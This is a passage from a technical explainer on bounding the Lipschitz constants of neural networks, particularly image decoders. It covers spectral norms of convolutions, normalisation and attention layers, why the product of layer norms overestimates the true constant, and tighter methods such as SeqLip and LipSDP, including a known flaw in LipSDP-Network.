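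The numbers in $W^{(t)}$ grow or shrink so fast that a program has to rescale the matrix at each step and undo the scaling at the end. This introduces rounding errors, which a strict proof has to account for. Tobler and colleagues wrote a program that accounts for them and checked it with Dafny, a programming language whose compiler verifies proofs about the code. Their program calculates with exact fractions, truncates each matrix to 16 decimal places, and adds a bound on what the truncation removed. On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of the test images at a perturbation size of 0.3, against 95.76% for the unverified method based on power iteration. The verified bound was almost as tight there, but computing it took about 20 minutes for a somewhat larger network and hours for one that takes small colour images.

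### Convolutions

Many image decoders enlarge their feature maps with transposed convolutions. Each input pixel places a scaled copy of the kernel in a larger output, and overlapping copies add up. The matrix of this operation is the transpose of an ordinary convolution's matrix. Transposing a matrix doesn't change its singular values, so the two have the same spectral norm.

A common mistake is to take the norm of the kernel instead. A kernel has four dimensions (output channels, input channels, height and width), and flattening the last three into one gives a small matrix whose spectral norm is easy to compute. Spectral normalisation, a training method, originally used this shortcut. Delattre and colleagues' 2023 paper calls the result "a loose proxy" for the convolution's norm. It can be smaller than the true norm, which makes it unsafe to use in an upper bound. For example, a single-channel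 3 × 3 kernel of ones flattens to a row of nine ones, which has norm 3. But the convolution makes a large constant image about nine times as bright, so its norm is close to 9.

The discrepancy arises because the flattened matrix acts on one patch of the image at a time, and each pixel belongs to up to $k^2$ overlapping patches for a $k \times k$ kernel. The squared lengths of all patches add up to at most $k^2$ times the squared length of the image, so $k$ times the flattened norm is a valid bound for a convolution that moves one pixel at a time (stride 1). In the example, this gives $3 \times 3 = 9$.

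The Fourier transform gives a tighter value by splitting a stride-1 convolution into small independent matrices. For an $n \times n$ image that wraps around at its edges (circular padding), there are $n^2$ matrices, one per spatial frequency, each with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The norm of the convolution is the largest of their norms, and Gram iteration can bound them all in parallel.

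Most networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it, so the circular value only approximates the layer's norm and can be slightly too low. For one layer of the image classifier ResNet18, the 2023 paper lists 4.39 from Gram iteration with circular padding and 4.41 from power iteration on the zero-padded layer. Power iteration can't exceed the true norm, so the circular value is too low here. The 2024 paper gives two fixes, a correction factor that approaches 1 for large images and a version of Gram iteration that convolves the kernel with itself and bounds the zero-padded layer directly.

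These methods assume stride 1, but a transposed convolution that doubles the image size has stride 2. It is equivalent to inserting zeros between the input pixels and then applying a stride-1 convolution. Inserting zeros doesn't change the input's Euclidean norm, so the spectral norm of the stride-1 convolution is still an upper bound on the layer's spectral norm, though perhaps a loose one.

Estimating each layer's norm accurately matters because the errors multiply. For VGG16, another classifier, Delattre and colleagues compared whole-network products with a reference computed with 100 power iterations per layer. The product from Gram iteration was 1.14 times the reference, and the products from two earlier methods were about 24 times and nearly 5 billion times the reference.

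### The other layers of an image decoder

**Upsampling.** Nearest-neighbour upsampling turns each pixel into a 2 × 2 block of copies. Each squared difference then appears four times, so all Euclidean distances double and the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly 2. Three such layers multiply the bound by 8. Part of a large product bound can therefore come from the choice of units, because the same visible change has twice the Euclidean length at twice the resolution, while the average change per pixel stays the same.

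**Batch normalisation** rescales each channel during training using the mean and variance of the current batch. At inference it uses stored values, so it is a fixed affine map that multiplies channel $i$ by $\gamma_i / \sqrt{s_i^2 + \epsilon}$, where $\gamma_i$ is a learned scale, $s_i^2$ is the stored variance and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest of these factors in absolute value. Delattre and colleagues remark that batch normalisation is "rarely considered" in the Lipschitz constant of a whole network, so a published product may leave it out.

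When batch normalisation directly follows a convolution or dense layer, it is better to fold its factors into that layer's weights and compute one norm. Suppose the layer's matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ and the factors are 0.5 and 2. The separate norms are 3 and 2, so their product is 6, but the folded matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(1.5, 2)$, which has norm 2. The same merging works for any run of linear layers with no activation between them, including upsampling and the convolution after it.

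**Skip connections.** A residual block contributes a factor of 1 plus its branch's Lipschitz constant. If the skip path contains a convolution or upsampling, that operation's norm replaces the 1. Ten blocks with identity skips and branch constants of 0.5 contribute $1.5^{10} \approx 58$. Some decoders instead concatenate two feature maps along the channel dimension. For this case, Luo and colleagues give the bound $\sqrt{L_1^2 + L_2^2}$, where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the constants of the two maps as functions of the same input.

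A final sigmoid contributes a factor of 1/4 to the product, and a final tanh contributes a factor of 1. Rescaling the output also changes the bound. Mapping tanh outputs from [−1, 1] to [0, 1] halves the bound, and converting pixels from [0, 1] to the usual [0, 255] multiplies it by 255.

For a small decoder that turns a latent vector into a 32 × 32 greyscale image, the calculation might look like this, with invented norms:

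| Layer | Factor |
|---|---|
| Dense layer to an 8 × 8 feature map, ReLU | 3 |
| Nearest-neighbour upsampling to 16 × 16 | 2 |
| Convolution with folded batch normalisation, ReLU | 1.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour upsampling to 32 × 32 | 2 |
| Convolution | 1.2 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 |

The product is 5.4, so a latent perturbation of length 0.1 moves the image by at most 0.54. When rounding the factors, round up.

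### Layers that break the recipe

Many newer decoders contain layers that this calculation can't handle usefully. In a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, one network generates a latent array and a decoder turns it into an image. Stable Diffusion's decoder contains two such kinds of layer, group normalisation and self-attention.

Layer normalisation computes the mean and variance from the current input, even at inference, so it is not an affine map. It subtracts the mean of the features and divides by $\sqrt{\text{variance} + \epsilon}$. Group normalisation does the same within groups of channels. If the features are nearly equal, their variance is close to zero and the division greatly magnifies small differences. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that the gain of layer normalisation diverges as the variance approaches zero. The $\epsilon$ term limits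 the gain to $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ times the largest learned scale. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the factor $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ is 1,000 per layer, so ten such layers contribute $10^{30}$ to the product.

This constant is finite and correct, but it is determined by inputs that the decoder may never produce. A local bound can be far smaller. For example, if the variance provably stays above 0.01 for all latent vectors in a ball, the factor over that ball drops from 1,000 to 10. Proving this requires bounds on the intermediate features, which the product of spectral norms doesn't provide.

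Dot-product self-attention is worse because it has no global Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance or any other $p$-norm, as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves. The layer takes a list of vectors, called tokens, which in an image decoder correspond to positions in the feature map. Each output is a weighted average of all the tokens after a linear map. The weights come from dot products between tokens, passed through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights summing to 1.

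The proof uses a token equal to zero. Its dot product with every token is zero, so all tokens get equal attention weight, however far apart they are. Moving it slightly raises some weights and lowers others, which changes the weighted average more when the tokens differ more. With three one-number tokens $0$, $R$ and $-R$ and all parameters set to 1, the first output changes at a rate of $(1 + 2R^2)/3$ as the first token moves. This rate grows without bound as $R$ increases, from 1 at $R = 1$ to 67 at $R = 10$ and about 6,700 at $R = 100$.

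A bound does exist if the tokens stay within a known distance of zero, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out. Luo and colleagues reproduce one by Castin and colleagues (2024) for a single attention head with $n$ tokens of length at most $r$:

$$\sqrt{3}\,\|W_V\|_2\sqrt{\|A\|_2^2\,r^4(4n+1) + n}.$$

Here $W_V$ is the linear map applied to the tokens before averaging, and $A$ is the matrix that defines the dot products, including their scaling. Even if both have norm 1, a 32 × 32 feature map with tokens of length up to 10 gives a factor of about 11,000. A normalisation layer just before the attention layer keeps the tokens bounded for every latent vector, so the two layers together have a finite but very large global Lipschitz constant.

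Luo and colleagues also describe a refinement by Yudin and colleagues (2025) that takes the attention weights into account. When each token puts nearly all its weight on one other token, small changes to the input hardly affect the weights, so the bound is smaller. But the formula depends on the input, so a guarantee for a whole region must use the formula's largest value in that region.

The alternative is to replace the layers that lack usable Lipschitz constants and retrain the network. Brau and colleagues describe several substitutes that have usable constants, including attention based on negative squared distances instead of dot products, and a normalisation that only subtracts the mean. But as of October 2026, they knew of no transformer (a network built around attention) certified against perturbations as large as those that convolutional classifiers can withstand.

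## Why is the product larger than the true constant, and by how much?

The product equals the true constant only when every layer stretches the same latent perturbation as much as it can, which rarely happens. The perturbation usually leaves one layer in a direction other than the one the next layer stretches most, and the ReLUs between layers remove part of it. In small trained networks with two inputs, where a dense search can come close to the true constant, the product has ranged from about 3 to more than 1,000 times that constant.

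### When the product is exact

Every weight matrix $W_k$ has a unit input vector $v_k$ that it stretches most, called its top right singular vector. The output $W_k v_k$ has length $\|W_k\|_2$ and points along a unit vector $u_k$, the top left singular vector. We assume for now that $v_k$ is unique up to sign.

Now follow a small perturbation that gains the full factor at every layer. It has to start along $v_1$, and it leaves $W_1$ along $u_1$. The ReLUs then set its entry to zero at every unit that is off. Losing a nonzero entry would shorten the perturbation, so every unit where $u_1$ has a nonzero entry must be on. The perturbation therefore arrives at $W_2$ still pointing along $u_1$, and it gains the full factor there only if $u_1$ is also the direction that $W_2$ stretches most. The same must hold at every later junction between two layers:

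$$D_k u_k = u_k \quad \text{and} \quad u_k = \pm v_{k+1}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K-1.$$

All these conditions must hold at the same latent vector, because that vector determines the activation pattern. Scaman and Virmaux give an equivalent condition and expect the singular vectors of real networks to be misaligned.

In the running example, the singular vectors are not aligned at the only junction. The matrices are $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ and $W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$, so $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$ are at right angles. The first layer triples only the first entry of a perturbation, and the second layer doubles only the second entry. No perturbation is stretched by both factors in full, so the true constant is 3, not 6. Replacing $W_2$ with $\mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ would leave both spectral norms and their product unchanged, but the true constant would rise to 6.

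Misalignment between layers can make the product larger than the true constant even without ReLUs. For example, $\mathrm{diag}(10, 0.1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.1, 10)$ multiply to the identity, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product of their norms is 100. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if a chain of square matrices multiplies to the identity, the product of their norms equals 1 only when each matrix stretches all directions equally.

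In image decoders, the product can also overestimate the Lipschitz constant where a convolution follows nearest-neighbour upsampling. Upsampling doubles the norm of every perturbation, but its output is made of 2 × 2 blocks of equal pixels, and the convolution may respond most strongly to finer patterns. For example, suppose the convolution subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, on an image that wraps around and has an even number of columns. Its spectral norm is 2, which it reaches on columns that alternate between 1 and −1. Upsampled images can't alternate that fast, because every column appears twice. The two layers together therefore have a Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$, while the product of their norms is 4. Merging the two layers, as described earlier, avoids this overestimate.

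Kuang and colleagues show that for almost every square weight matrix and bias vector, the Lipschitz constant of a single ReLU layer is exactly the spectral norm of its weight matrix, because some input turns all the units on. This argument can fail when a layer has more units than inputs, as decoder layers often do. For example, the two units in the earlier layer with one input and weights 1 and −1 are never on together.

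### How well do random directions align?

Scaman and Virmaux estimated the loss at a junction between two layers whose most-stretched directions have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that each matrix stretches only one direction and sends everything at right angles to it to zero. Then

$$\|W_2 D_1 W_1\|_2 = \|W_2\|_2\,\|W_1\|_2\,\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\,u_i v_i\Big|,$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the entries of $u_1$ and $v_2$, and $d_i$ is 1 if hidden unit $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The sum is the share of the product that survives the junction. It equals 1 if the two directions agree and all the units are on.

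If $u_1$ and $v_2$ are independent random directions, about half of the terms $u_i v_i$ are positive and half are negative. The activation pattern that preserves most turns on only the units with positive terms, or only those with negative terms. In a wide layer, each entry of a random unit vector is close to a standard Gaussian number divided by $\sqrt{n}$, and a standard Gaussian has mean absolute value $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The terms therefore have an average size of $\frac{2}{\pi n}$. Adding up the half that are positive gives

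$$\frac{n}{2} \cdot \frac{2}{\pi n} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32.$$

A network with five weight matrices has four junctions, so the product would be too large by a factor of at least $\pi^4 \approx 97$.

The factor could be even larger, because $1/\pi$ assumes that the best pattern occurs. If a pattern turns on half the units regardless of the signs, positive and negative terms partly cancel, and the typical size of the sum is only $1/\sqrt{2n}$, or 0.07 with 100 units.

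The figure of $1/\pi$ rests on three assumptions: the layers are very wide, their singular vectors are independent and uniformly random, and the second-largest singular value of each matrix is negligible. Scaman and Virmaux point out that the singular vectors of trained layers are not independent and that the other singular values may not be small. They present $\pi^{K-1}$ as the best improvement one could hope for from a method that tracks the alignment.

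The last assumption matters a great deal. Let $r$ be the ratio of the second singular value to the largest, and take it to be the same in every matrix. A theorem of Scaman and Virmaux then limits the share that survives each junction, for wide layers with random directions, to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - 2r}{\pi^2} + 2r + r^2}.$$

The formula gives $1/\pi$ when $r = 0$ and 0.54 when $r = 0.1$, which reduces the guaranteed loss over four junctions from a factor of 97 to about 12. Once $r$ exceeds about 0.41, the formula gives a value above 1 and no longer guarantees any loss. The two largest singular values of a big Gaussian matrix are nearly equal, so the lemma can't explain why the bound is loose in a randomly initialised network, where the looseness has a different cause.

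### Units that never turn on

Activation patterns that no latent vector can produce are another source of slack. Kuang and colleagues give an extreme case with one unit in each of two layers:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x), \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y).$$

The product of the spectral norms is one million, but the true Lipschitz constant is 0. Since $y$ is never negative, $-1000y$ is never positive, so $z$ is always 0.

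The second unit is "dead", or off for every input. If the decoder's latent vectors can take any value, a first-layer unit with any nonzero weight cannot be dead, because some input turns it on. Units in later layers can be dead because their inputs are the outputs of other ReLUs, which cannot take every combination of values. A dead unit has no effect on the output, but its weights still count towards the spectral norms.

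It can be hard to tell whether a unit matters. Consider another of their constructions, with thresholds of 0 and 1:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(t)\big),$$

where $t$ is a value computed by earlier layers. The output changes with $t$ only while $t$ is between 0 and 1, and there it changes with a slope of minus one million. If the earlier layers can produce values in that interval, the network may be extremely sensitive. If they produce only values above 1, the output is constant. The spectral norms can be identical in both cases, and deciding between them requires knowing which intermediate values can occur. That is part of what makes the exact constant hard to compute.

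### Biases

The product does not depend on the biases, but the true constant does. Consider the function

$$f_b(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x + b).$$

The network $f_b(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x + b)$ has two weight matrices, each with entries 1 and −1 and spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the product of the norms is 2 for every $b$. When $b = 0$, exactly one unit is on at any nonzero $x$, and $f_0(x) = x$, so the true constant is 1. When $b = 1$, both units are on for $x$ between −1 and 1, where $f_1(x) = 2x$, so the true constant is 2 and the bound is exact.

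The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere, so it is 2 for any positive $b$, however small. With $b = 0.001$, the slope is 2 only between −0.001 and 0.001, and 1 everywhere else. Moving $x$ from −1 to 1 then changes the output by 2.002, an average slope of 1.001.

With more hidden units, the biases can make a much larger difference. Kuang and colleagues use a function with one input, one output and an even number $d$ of hidden units:

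$$x \mapsto \sum_{i=1}^{d} (-1)^i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x + b_i).$$

Each weight matrix has $d$ entries of size 1, so each norm is $\sqrt{d}$ and the product is $d$. If all the biases are equal, the terms cancel in pairs and the function is zero everywhere. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, only the negative terms are active for $x$ between −1 and 1, and their slopes add up to $-d/2$. With 100 hidden units, the product is 100 for both networks, but the true constants are 0 and 50. Any bound computed from the weights alone is the same for both networks, so it must be at least 50 even for the network that is zero everywhere.

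Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) show in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* that setting all the biases of a ReLU network to zero never raises its Lipschitz constant. Far from the origin, the fixed biases become negligible, so the network behaves approximately like its version without biases. Its Lipschitz constant must therefore be at least as large as that version's.

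The case $b = 0$ also shows that the norm of the plain matrix product, $\|W_K \cdots W_1\|_2$, can exceed the true constant. *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Zhou and Schoellig, 2019) uses this norm as a lower bound for networks with 1-Lipschitz activations, including ReLUs. For $f_0$, the plain matrix product is $1 \times 1 + (-1) \times (-1) = 2$, but the true constant is 1. The plain product is the Jacobian with every unit on, and in $f_0$ the two units are never on together. Its norm is a valid lower bound for a ReLU network only if some latent vector turns on all the units at once.

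### Rescaling

A ReLU satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda t) = \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ for every positive $\lambda$, so multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the decoder's output unchanged. This rescaling can still change the product of spectral norms.

Doing this to the second hidden unit of the running example gives

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 100 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.02 \end{pmatrix}.$$

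The function and its true constant of 3 are unchanged, but the product has risen from 6 to 100. A larger factor would raise it further. Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product. The opposite adjustment can lower the product, in this example to 3.

Scaling the units of one layer by different positive factors, and reversing the scaling in the next layer, leaves a ReLU decoder's outputs unchanged but can change the product of spectral norms. If every unit is scaled by the same factor, the two changes cancel in the product. Because the product depends on the particular weights, two decoders with identical outputs can have very different products, so a larger product is not evidence that one decoder is more sensitive than another.

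### Random networks

A randomly initialised network shows how quickly the product can grow with depth while the actual sensitivity hardly changes. A common choice for a ReLU layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs is to draw each weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/n$. Zhou and Schoellig apply a standard result on random matrices: a Gaussian matrix with $m$ rows, $n$ columns and standard deviation $\sigma$ has an expected spectral norm of at most $\sigma(\sqrt{m} + \sqrt{n})$, which is close to the actual value for large matrices. For a square layer this gives

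$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \times 2\sqrt{n} = 2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83,$$

whatever the width. Ten such layers have a product of about $(2\sqrt{2})^{10} = 32{,}768$.

A typical perturbation grows far less. If a vector has length 1, each entry of its image under $W$ has variance $2/n$. The ReLUs turn off half of the units on average, which halves the expected squared length from 2 to 1. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, give this as the reason for choosing a variance of $2/n$. Only the last layer, which has no ReLU, doubles the mean squared length, so the root-mean-square magnification across all ten layers is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$.

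That is an average, and an attacker would look for the worst direction. In a wide decoder with a short latent vector, even the worst direction at a given point is mild. Take 100 latent entries and nine hidden layers of 10,000 units, with weights of variance $2/10{,}000$. The changes that a latent perturbation can cause in a hidden layer fill only a 100-dimensional slice of a 10,000-dimensional space. The directions that the next matrix stretches by 2.83 lie almost entirely outside that slice. With half the units on, the part of the matrix that matters behaves like a Gaussian matrix with about 5,000 rows and 100 columns, and its expected norm is at most

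$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{10{,}000}}\,\big(\sqrt{5{,}000} + \sqrt{100}\big) \approx 1.14.$$

Nine of these layers magnify the worst perturbation by a factor of at most $1.14^9 \approx 3.3$ on average, while the product of their spectral norms is about 6,400.

This calculation applies to one latent vector chosen in advance. The Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all of them, and some region could be much steeper than the rest. Dirksen and colleagues rule this out for sufficiently wide random networks without biases. They show that the map from the input to the last hidden layer, which is a vector-valued network like a decoder, has a Lipschitz constant below a fixed number. For a network with $L$ hidden layers, $d$ inputs and a single output whose last weights have variance 1, they prove matching upper and lower bounds, so that

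$$c\,\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)} \;\le\; \text{Lipschitz constant} \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)}$$

with high probability, where $c$ and $C$ are fixed positive numbers. Going from one hidden layer to nine multiplies $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ by 1.8. It multiplies the product of spectral norms by about 4,096.

The theorem applies only when each layer has at least a constant times $d L^6 \ln(eL)$ units. For 100 inputs and nine hidden layers, that is 170 million units per layer even if the constant is 1. The upper bound alone requires fewer units, but still millions. At realistic widths, the result can therefore help explain the mechanism but cannot certify a particular decoder.

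Less is known about networks with biases. Geuchen and colleagues showed that with one hidden layer the constant is of order $\sqrt{d}$ for any distribution of the biases. For deeper networks they proved a lower bound of $\sqrt{d}/4$, assuming symmetric biases and enough width, but their upper bound grew exponentially with depth. For biases drawn from a fixed, well-behaved symmetric distribution such as a Gaussian, Dirksen and colleagues have since proved an upper bound of order $\sqrt{d}\,(\sqrt{L} + \sqrt{\ln N})$, where $N$ is the width.

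These theorems contradict part of Zhou and Schoellig's analysis. They used the plain matrix product as a lower bound and conjectured that the Lipschitz constant of a random network grows exponentially with depth once the weights are large enough. At a variance of $2/n$, their formula predicts growth by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ per layer. For wide ReLU networks without biases, the constant actually grows only as $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$. Their estimate is too high because the plain product leaves out the halving by the ReLUs. For larger variances, the constant grows exponentially, but more slowly than they estimated.

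Their formula for a single layer is more accurate, even after training. Zhou and Schoellig found that it overestimated the spectral norms in two small trained regression networks by 6% to 13%. However, training can also change how the layers align, which can't be determined from the size of each matrix.

### Measurements on trained networks

In the best-known measurements, from 2018, Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks of several depths, with 20 units per layer, to fit 15,000 points drawn from a random smooth function of two inputs. With only two inputs, a fine grid search gives a lower bound close to the true constant.

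They also trained convolutional classifiers on the MNIST handwritten digits. A grid over hundreds of pixels would have too many points to evaluate, so they searched for the largest Jacobian norm with simulated annealing, a randomised optimisation method.

| Layers | Two inputs: product | Two inputs: grid search | MNIST: product | MNIST: largest slope found by annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.6 | 174 | 25.5 |
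| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 790 | 22.2 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 | 12,141 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 4,500,000 | 107.8 |

For the two-input networks, the product exceeds the true constant by factors of about 5, 19, 45 and 1,100. From four layers to ten, the true constant grows less than threefold, while the product grows almost 600-fold. If the excess is spread evenly over the junctions between layers, each junction contributes a factor of 1.7 to 2.2. This is less than the factor of $\pi$ in the idealised calculation, as expected for layers with several sizeable singular values.

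The size of the overestimate is much less certain for MNIST. In the ten-layer MNIST network, the product is about 42,000 times the largest slope that annealing found, but the search may have missed far steeper places. On the ten-layer network with two inputs, annealing found a slope of only 5.8, while the grid found 17.1. For the MNIST network, Scaman and Virmaux's tighter upper estimate, SeqLip, is 5.4 times smaller than the product. The product therefore probably overestimates that network's true constant by a factor between 5 and 42,000.

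For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product was $3.62 \times 10^7$. A large product alone does not show how loose the bound is. Scaman and Virmaux thought this one was probably well above the true constant, but did not establish by how much.

More recent measurements on small networks show much smaller gaps. In Khromov and Singh's two-input classifier, the product was 2.7 times the largest sampled slope. Kuang and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units to at least 97% test accuracy, and its product was 26.78. Semidefinite programming gave a tighter upper bound of 17.88, so the product was at least about 1.5 times the true constant.

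Rescaling that classifier's hidden units without changing its outputs reduced the product to 21.94. More than half of the difference between the original product and the tighter bound therefore came from how the weights were scaled.

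## Which tighter bounds can be computed?

Several methods prove Lipschitz bounds below the product of spectral norms. Some bounds are global, and others are local and hold only near a chosen latent vector. Local bounds can be much smaller, partly because they account for the biases.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

To prove that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, Scaman and Virmaux turned a known hard problem into a question about a two-layer network. In the known problem, we are given vectors $h_1, \dots, h_m$ and have to choose a vector $\sigma$, with every entry between 0 and 1, that maximises

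$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} (h_i^\top \sigma)^2.$$

This function is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the cube, where every entry of $\sigma$ is 0 or 1. Now build a ReLU network without biases whose first matrix $W_1$ has the vectors $h_i$ as its columns and whose second matrix $W_2$ is a single row of ones. If $\sigma$ is the activation pattern, the Jacobian is

$$W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,W_1 = (h_1^\top \sigma, \dots, h_m^\top \sigma).$$

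The spectral norm of a single row is its length, so the squared norm equals the sum above. The proof also requires $W_1$ to have full rank, so that each pattern has an input that produces it. The square of the network's Lipschitz constant is then the answer to the hard problem.

Max-cut, a well-known graph problem, shows where the difficulty comes from. The task is to divide a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The corresponding network has one hidden unit per node, which is on ($\sigma_i = 1$) for one group and off ($\sigma_i = 0$) for the other. An edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ contributes $(\sigma_i - \sigma_j)^2$, which is 1 if the edge joins the two groups and 0 otherwise. A small extra term gives the matrix full rank. Finding the steepest region of this network means finding the best division of the graph.

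Jordan and Dimakis (2021) note in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* that even approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard in general. Such hardness results concern the worst case, and small networks can be much easier. Scaman and Virmaux found grid search efficient for up to about five inputs, but with 20 latent entries, a grid of ten points per entry has $10^{20}$ points.

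### Rescaling the hidden units

The cheapest improvement keeps the product bound but first rescales the hidden units, which can lower the product without changing a ReLU decoder's output. In a two-layer decoder, if the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the factors that multiply the incoming weights, the product becomes

$$\|W_2\Lambda^{-1}\|_2\,\|\Lambda W_1\|_2,$$

and we can choose $\Lambda$ to make it as small as possible. In the running example, $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ and $W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$. Scaling the second unit by $\lambda$ gives $\max(3, \lambda) \times \max(1, 2/\lambda)$. For any $\lambda$ between 2 and 3 this equals 3, which is the true constant. The original product was 6.

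Kuang and colleagues show that the same bound holds for other 1-Lipschitz activations, such as tanh, even though rescaling a tanh network would change its output. The reason is that diagonal matrices commute, so

$$W_2 D W_1 = (W_2\Lambda^{-1})\,D\,(\Lambda W_1)$$

for any diagonal matrix of slopes $D$. The scaling then appears only in the proof and the network itself stays as it was. Every choice of $\Lambda$ gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early makes the bound looser but never wrong.

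Rescaling has a limit, which a function with one input and two hidden units makes visible:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x + b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + c).$$

Its weight matrices have norms $\sqrt5$ and $\sqrt2$, so the product is about 3.16. The best rescaling lowers this only to 3, because the same bound must hold when absolute values replace the ReLUs, and the slope of $|2x + b| - |x + c|$ reaches 3 for some biases. To get below 3, a method has to use the fact that a ReLU's slope is never negative.

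### Bounding pairs of layers

For two layers, Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip computes the largest norm of $W_2 D W_1$ over all on/off patterns $D$, including any that no input produces. For $f$, the four patterns give slopes of 0, 2, −1 and 1, so the bound is 2.

In a deeper network the number of combined patterns is too large, so SeqLip treats each junction between two weight matrices separately. Write each matrix as its singular value decomposition, $W_k = U_k \Sigma_k V_k^\top$. For three layers the bound is

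$$\max_{D_2}\big\|\Sigma_3 V_3^\top D_2 U_2 \Sigma_2^{1/2}\big\|_2 \;\times\; \max_{D_1}\big\|\Sigma_2^{1/2} V_2^\top D_1 U_1 \Sigma_1\big\|_2.$$

The middle matrix belongs to both junctions, so each junction's factor gets the square root of that matrix's singular values. Each maximum measures how well two neighbouring layers can align, but there may be no single perturbation that achieves both maxima.

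A layer of 20 units has about a million on/off patterns, which a computer can check one by one. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent instead, in a version they call Greedy SeqLip. Its results were within 1% of the exact maximum wherever they could compute both, but gradient ascent can miss the maximum, so Greedy SeqLip gives an estimate, not a proven bound. For AlexNet it gave 5.45 million, about a seventh of the product. For the ten-layer network with two inputs, SeqLip gave 2,463, about an eighth of the product but still far above the true constant of about 17.

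### Using the slope restriction

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, computes a proven bound using the ReLU's slope restriction. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) traces the approach to control theory, where engineers use quadratic inequalities to describe components they cannot model exactly.

The function $f$ is small enough to do the calculation by hand. Suppose $x$ changes by $d$, and the outputs of the two ReLUs change by $p$ and $q$. The inputs to the ReLUs change by $2d$ and $d$. A ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and never further, so

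$$p(2d - p) \ge 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad q(d - q) \ge 0.$$

The output of $f$ changes by $p - q$. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

$$4d^2 - (p - q)^2 = 2\,p(2d - p) + 4\,q(d - q) + (2d - p - q)^2 + 2q^2.$$

Nothing on the right-hand side can be negative, so $|p - q| \le 2|d|$. This proves a Lipschitz bound of 2.

LipSDP automates the search for such an identity. It looks for non-negative multipliers, here 2 and 4, and for the smallest squared bound, here 4, such that the remainder is never negative. A quadratic expression is never negative exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Optimising under a condition of this kind is called semidefinite programming, and standard solvers can find the best solution. For a two-layer decoder, the condition is

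$$\begin{pmatrix} I & -\tfrac12 W_1^\top \Lambda \\ -\tfrac12 \Lambda W_1 & \Lambda - F\,W_2^\top W_2 \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0,$$

where $\succeq 0$ means "has no negative eigenvalues" and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds one multiplier per hidden unit. The solver makes $F$ as large as possible, and the Lipschitz bound is $1/\sqrt{F}$. In the example, $F = 1/4$ and $\Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(1/2, 1)$, which are the multipliers 2 and 4 divided by 4. Each further hidden layer adds one row and one column of blocks.

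This condition does not include the biases. If $b = c = 0$, both units of $f$ turn on at $x = 0$, the slope is 0 or 1, and the true constant is 1. LipSDP still gives 2, because its bound must also hold for other biases. With $b = 2$ and $c = 0$, for example, the first unit turns on earlier and the slope reaches 2. Any bound computed from these weights alone must therefore be at least 2.

### An error in the original method

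The 2019 paper presented three versions of LipSDP. The strongest, LipSDP-Network, is invalid. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) cites a counterexample from Pauli and colleagues (2021) and uses only the other two versions. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per hidden unit, as above. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes it faster to compute but gives a looser bound.

The faulty version also applied the slope restriction to the difference between two units. This extra inequality implies that if the inputs to two ReLUs change by equal amounts, their outputs do too, which is false when one unit is on and the other is off. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(z + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, the extra inequality would give a Lipschitz constant of 0, but the true constant is 1. Published bounds from this version are therefore not certificates, even if they happen to be correct.

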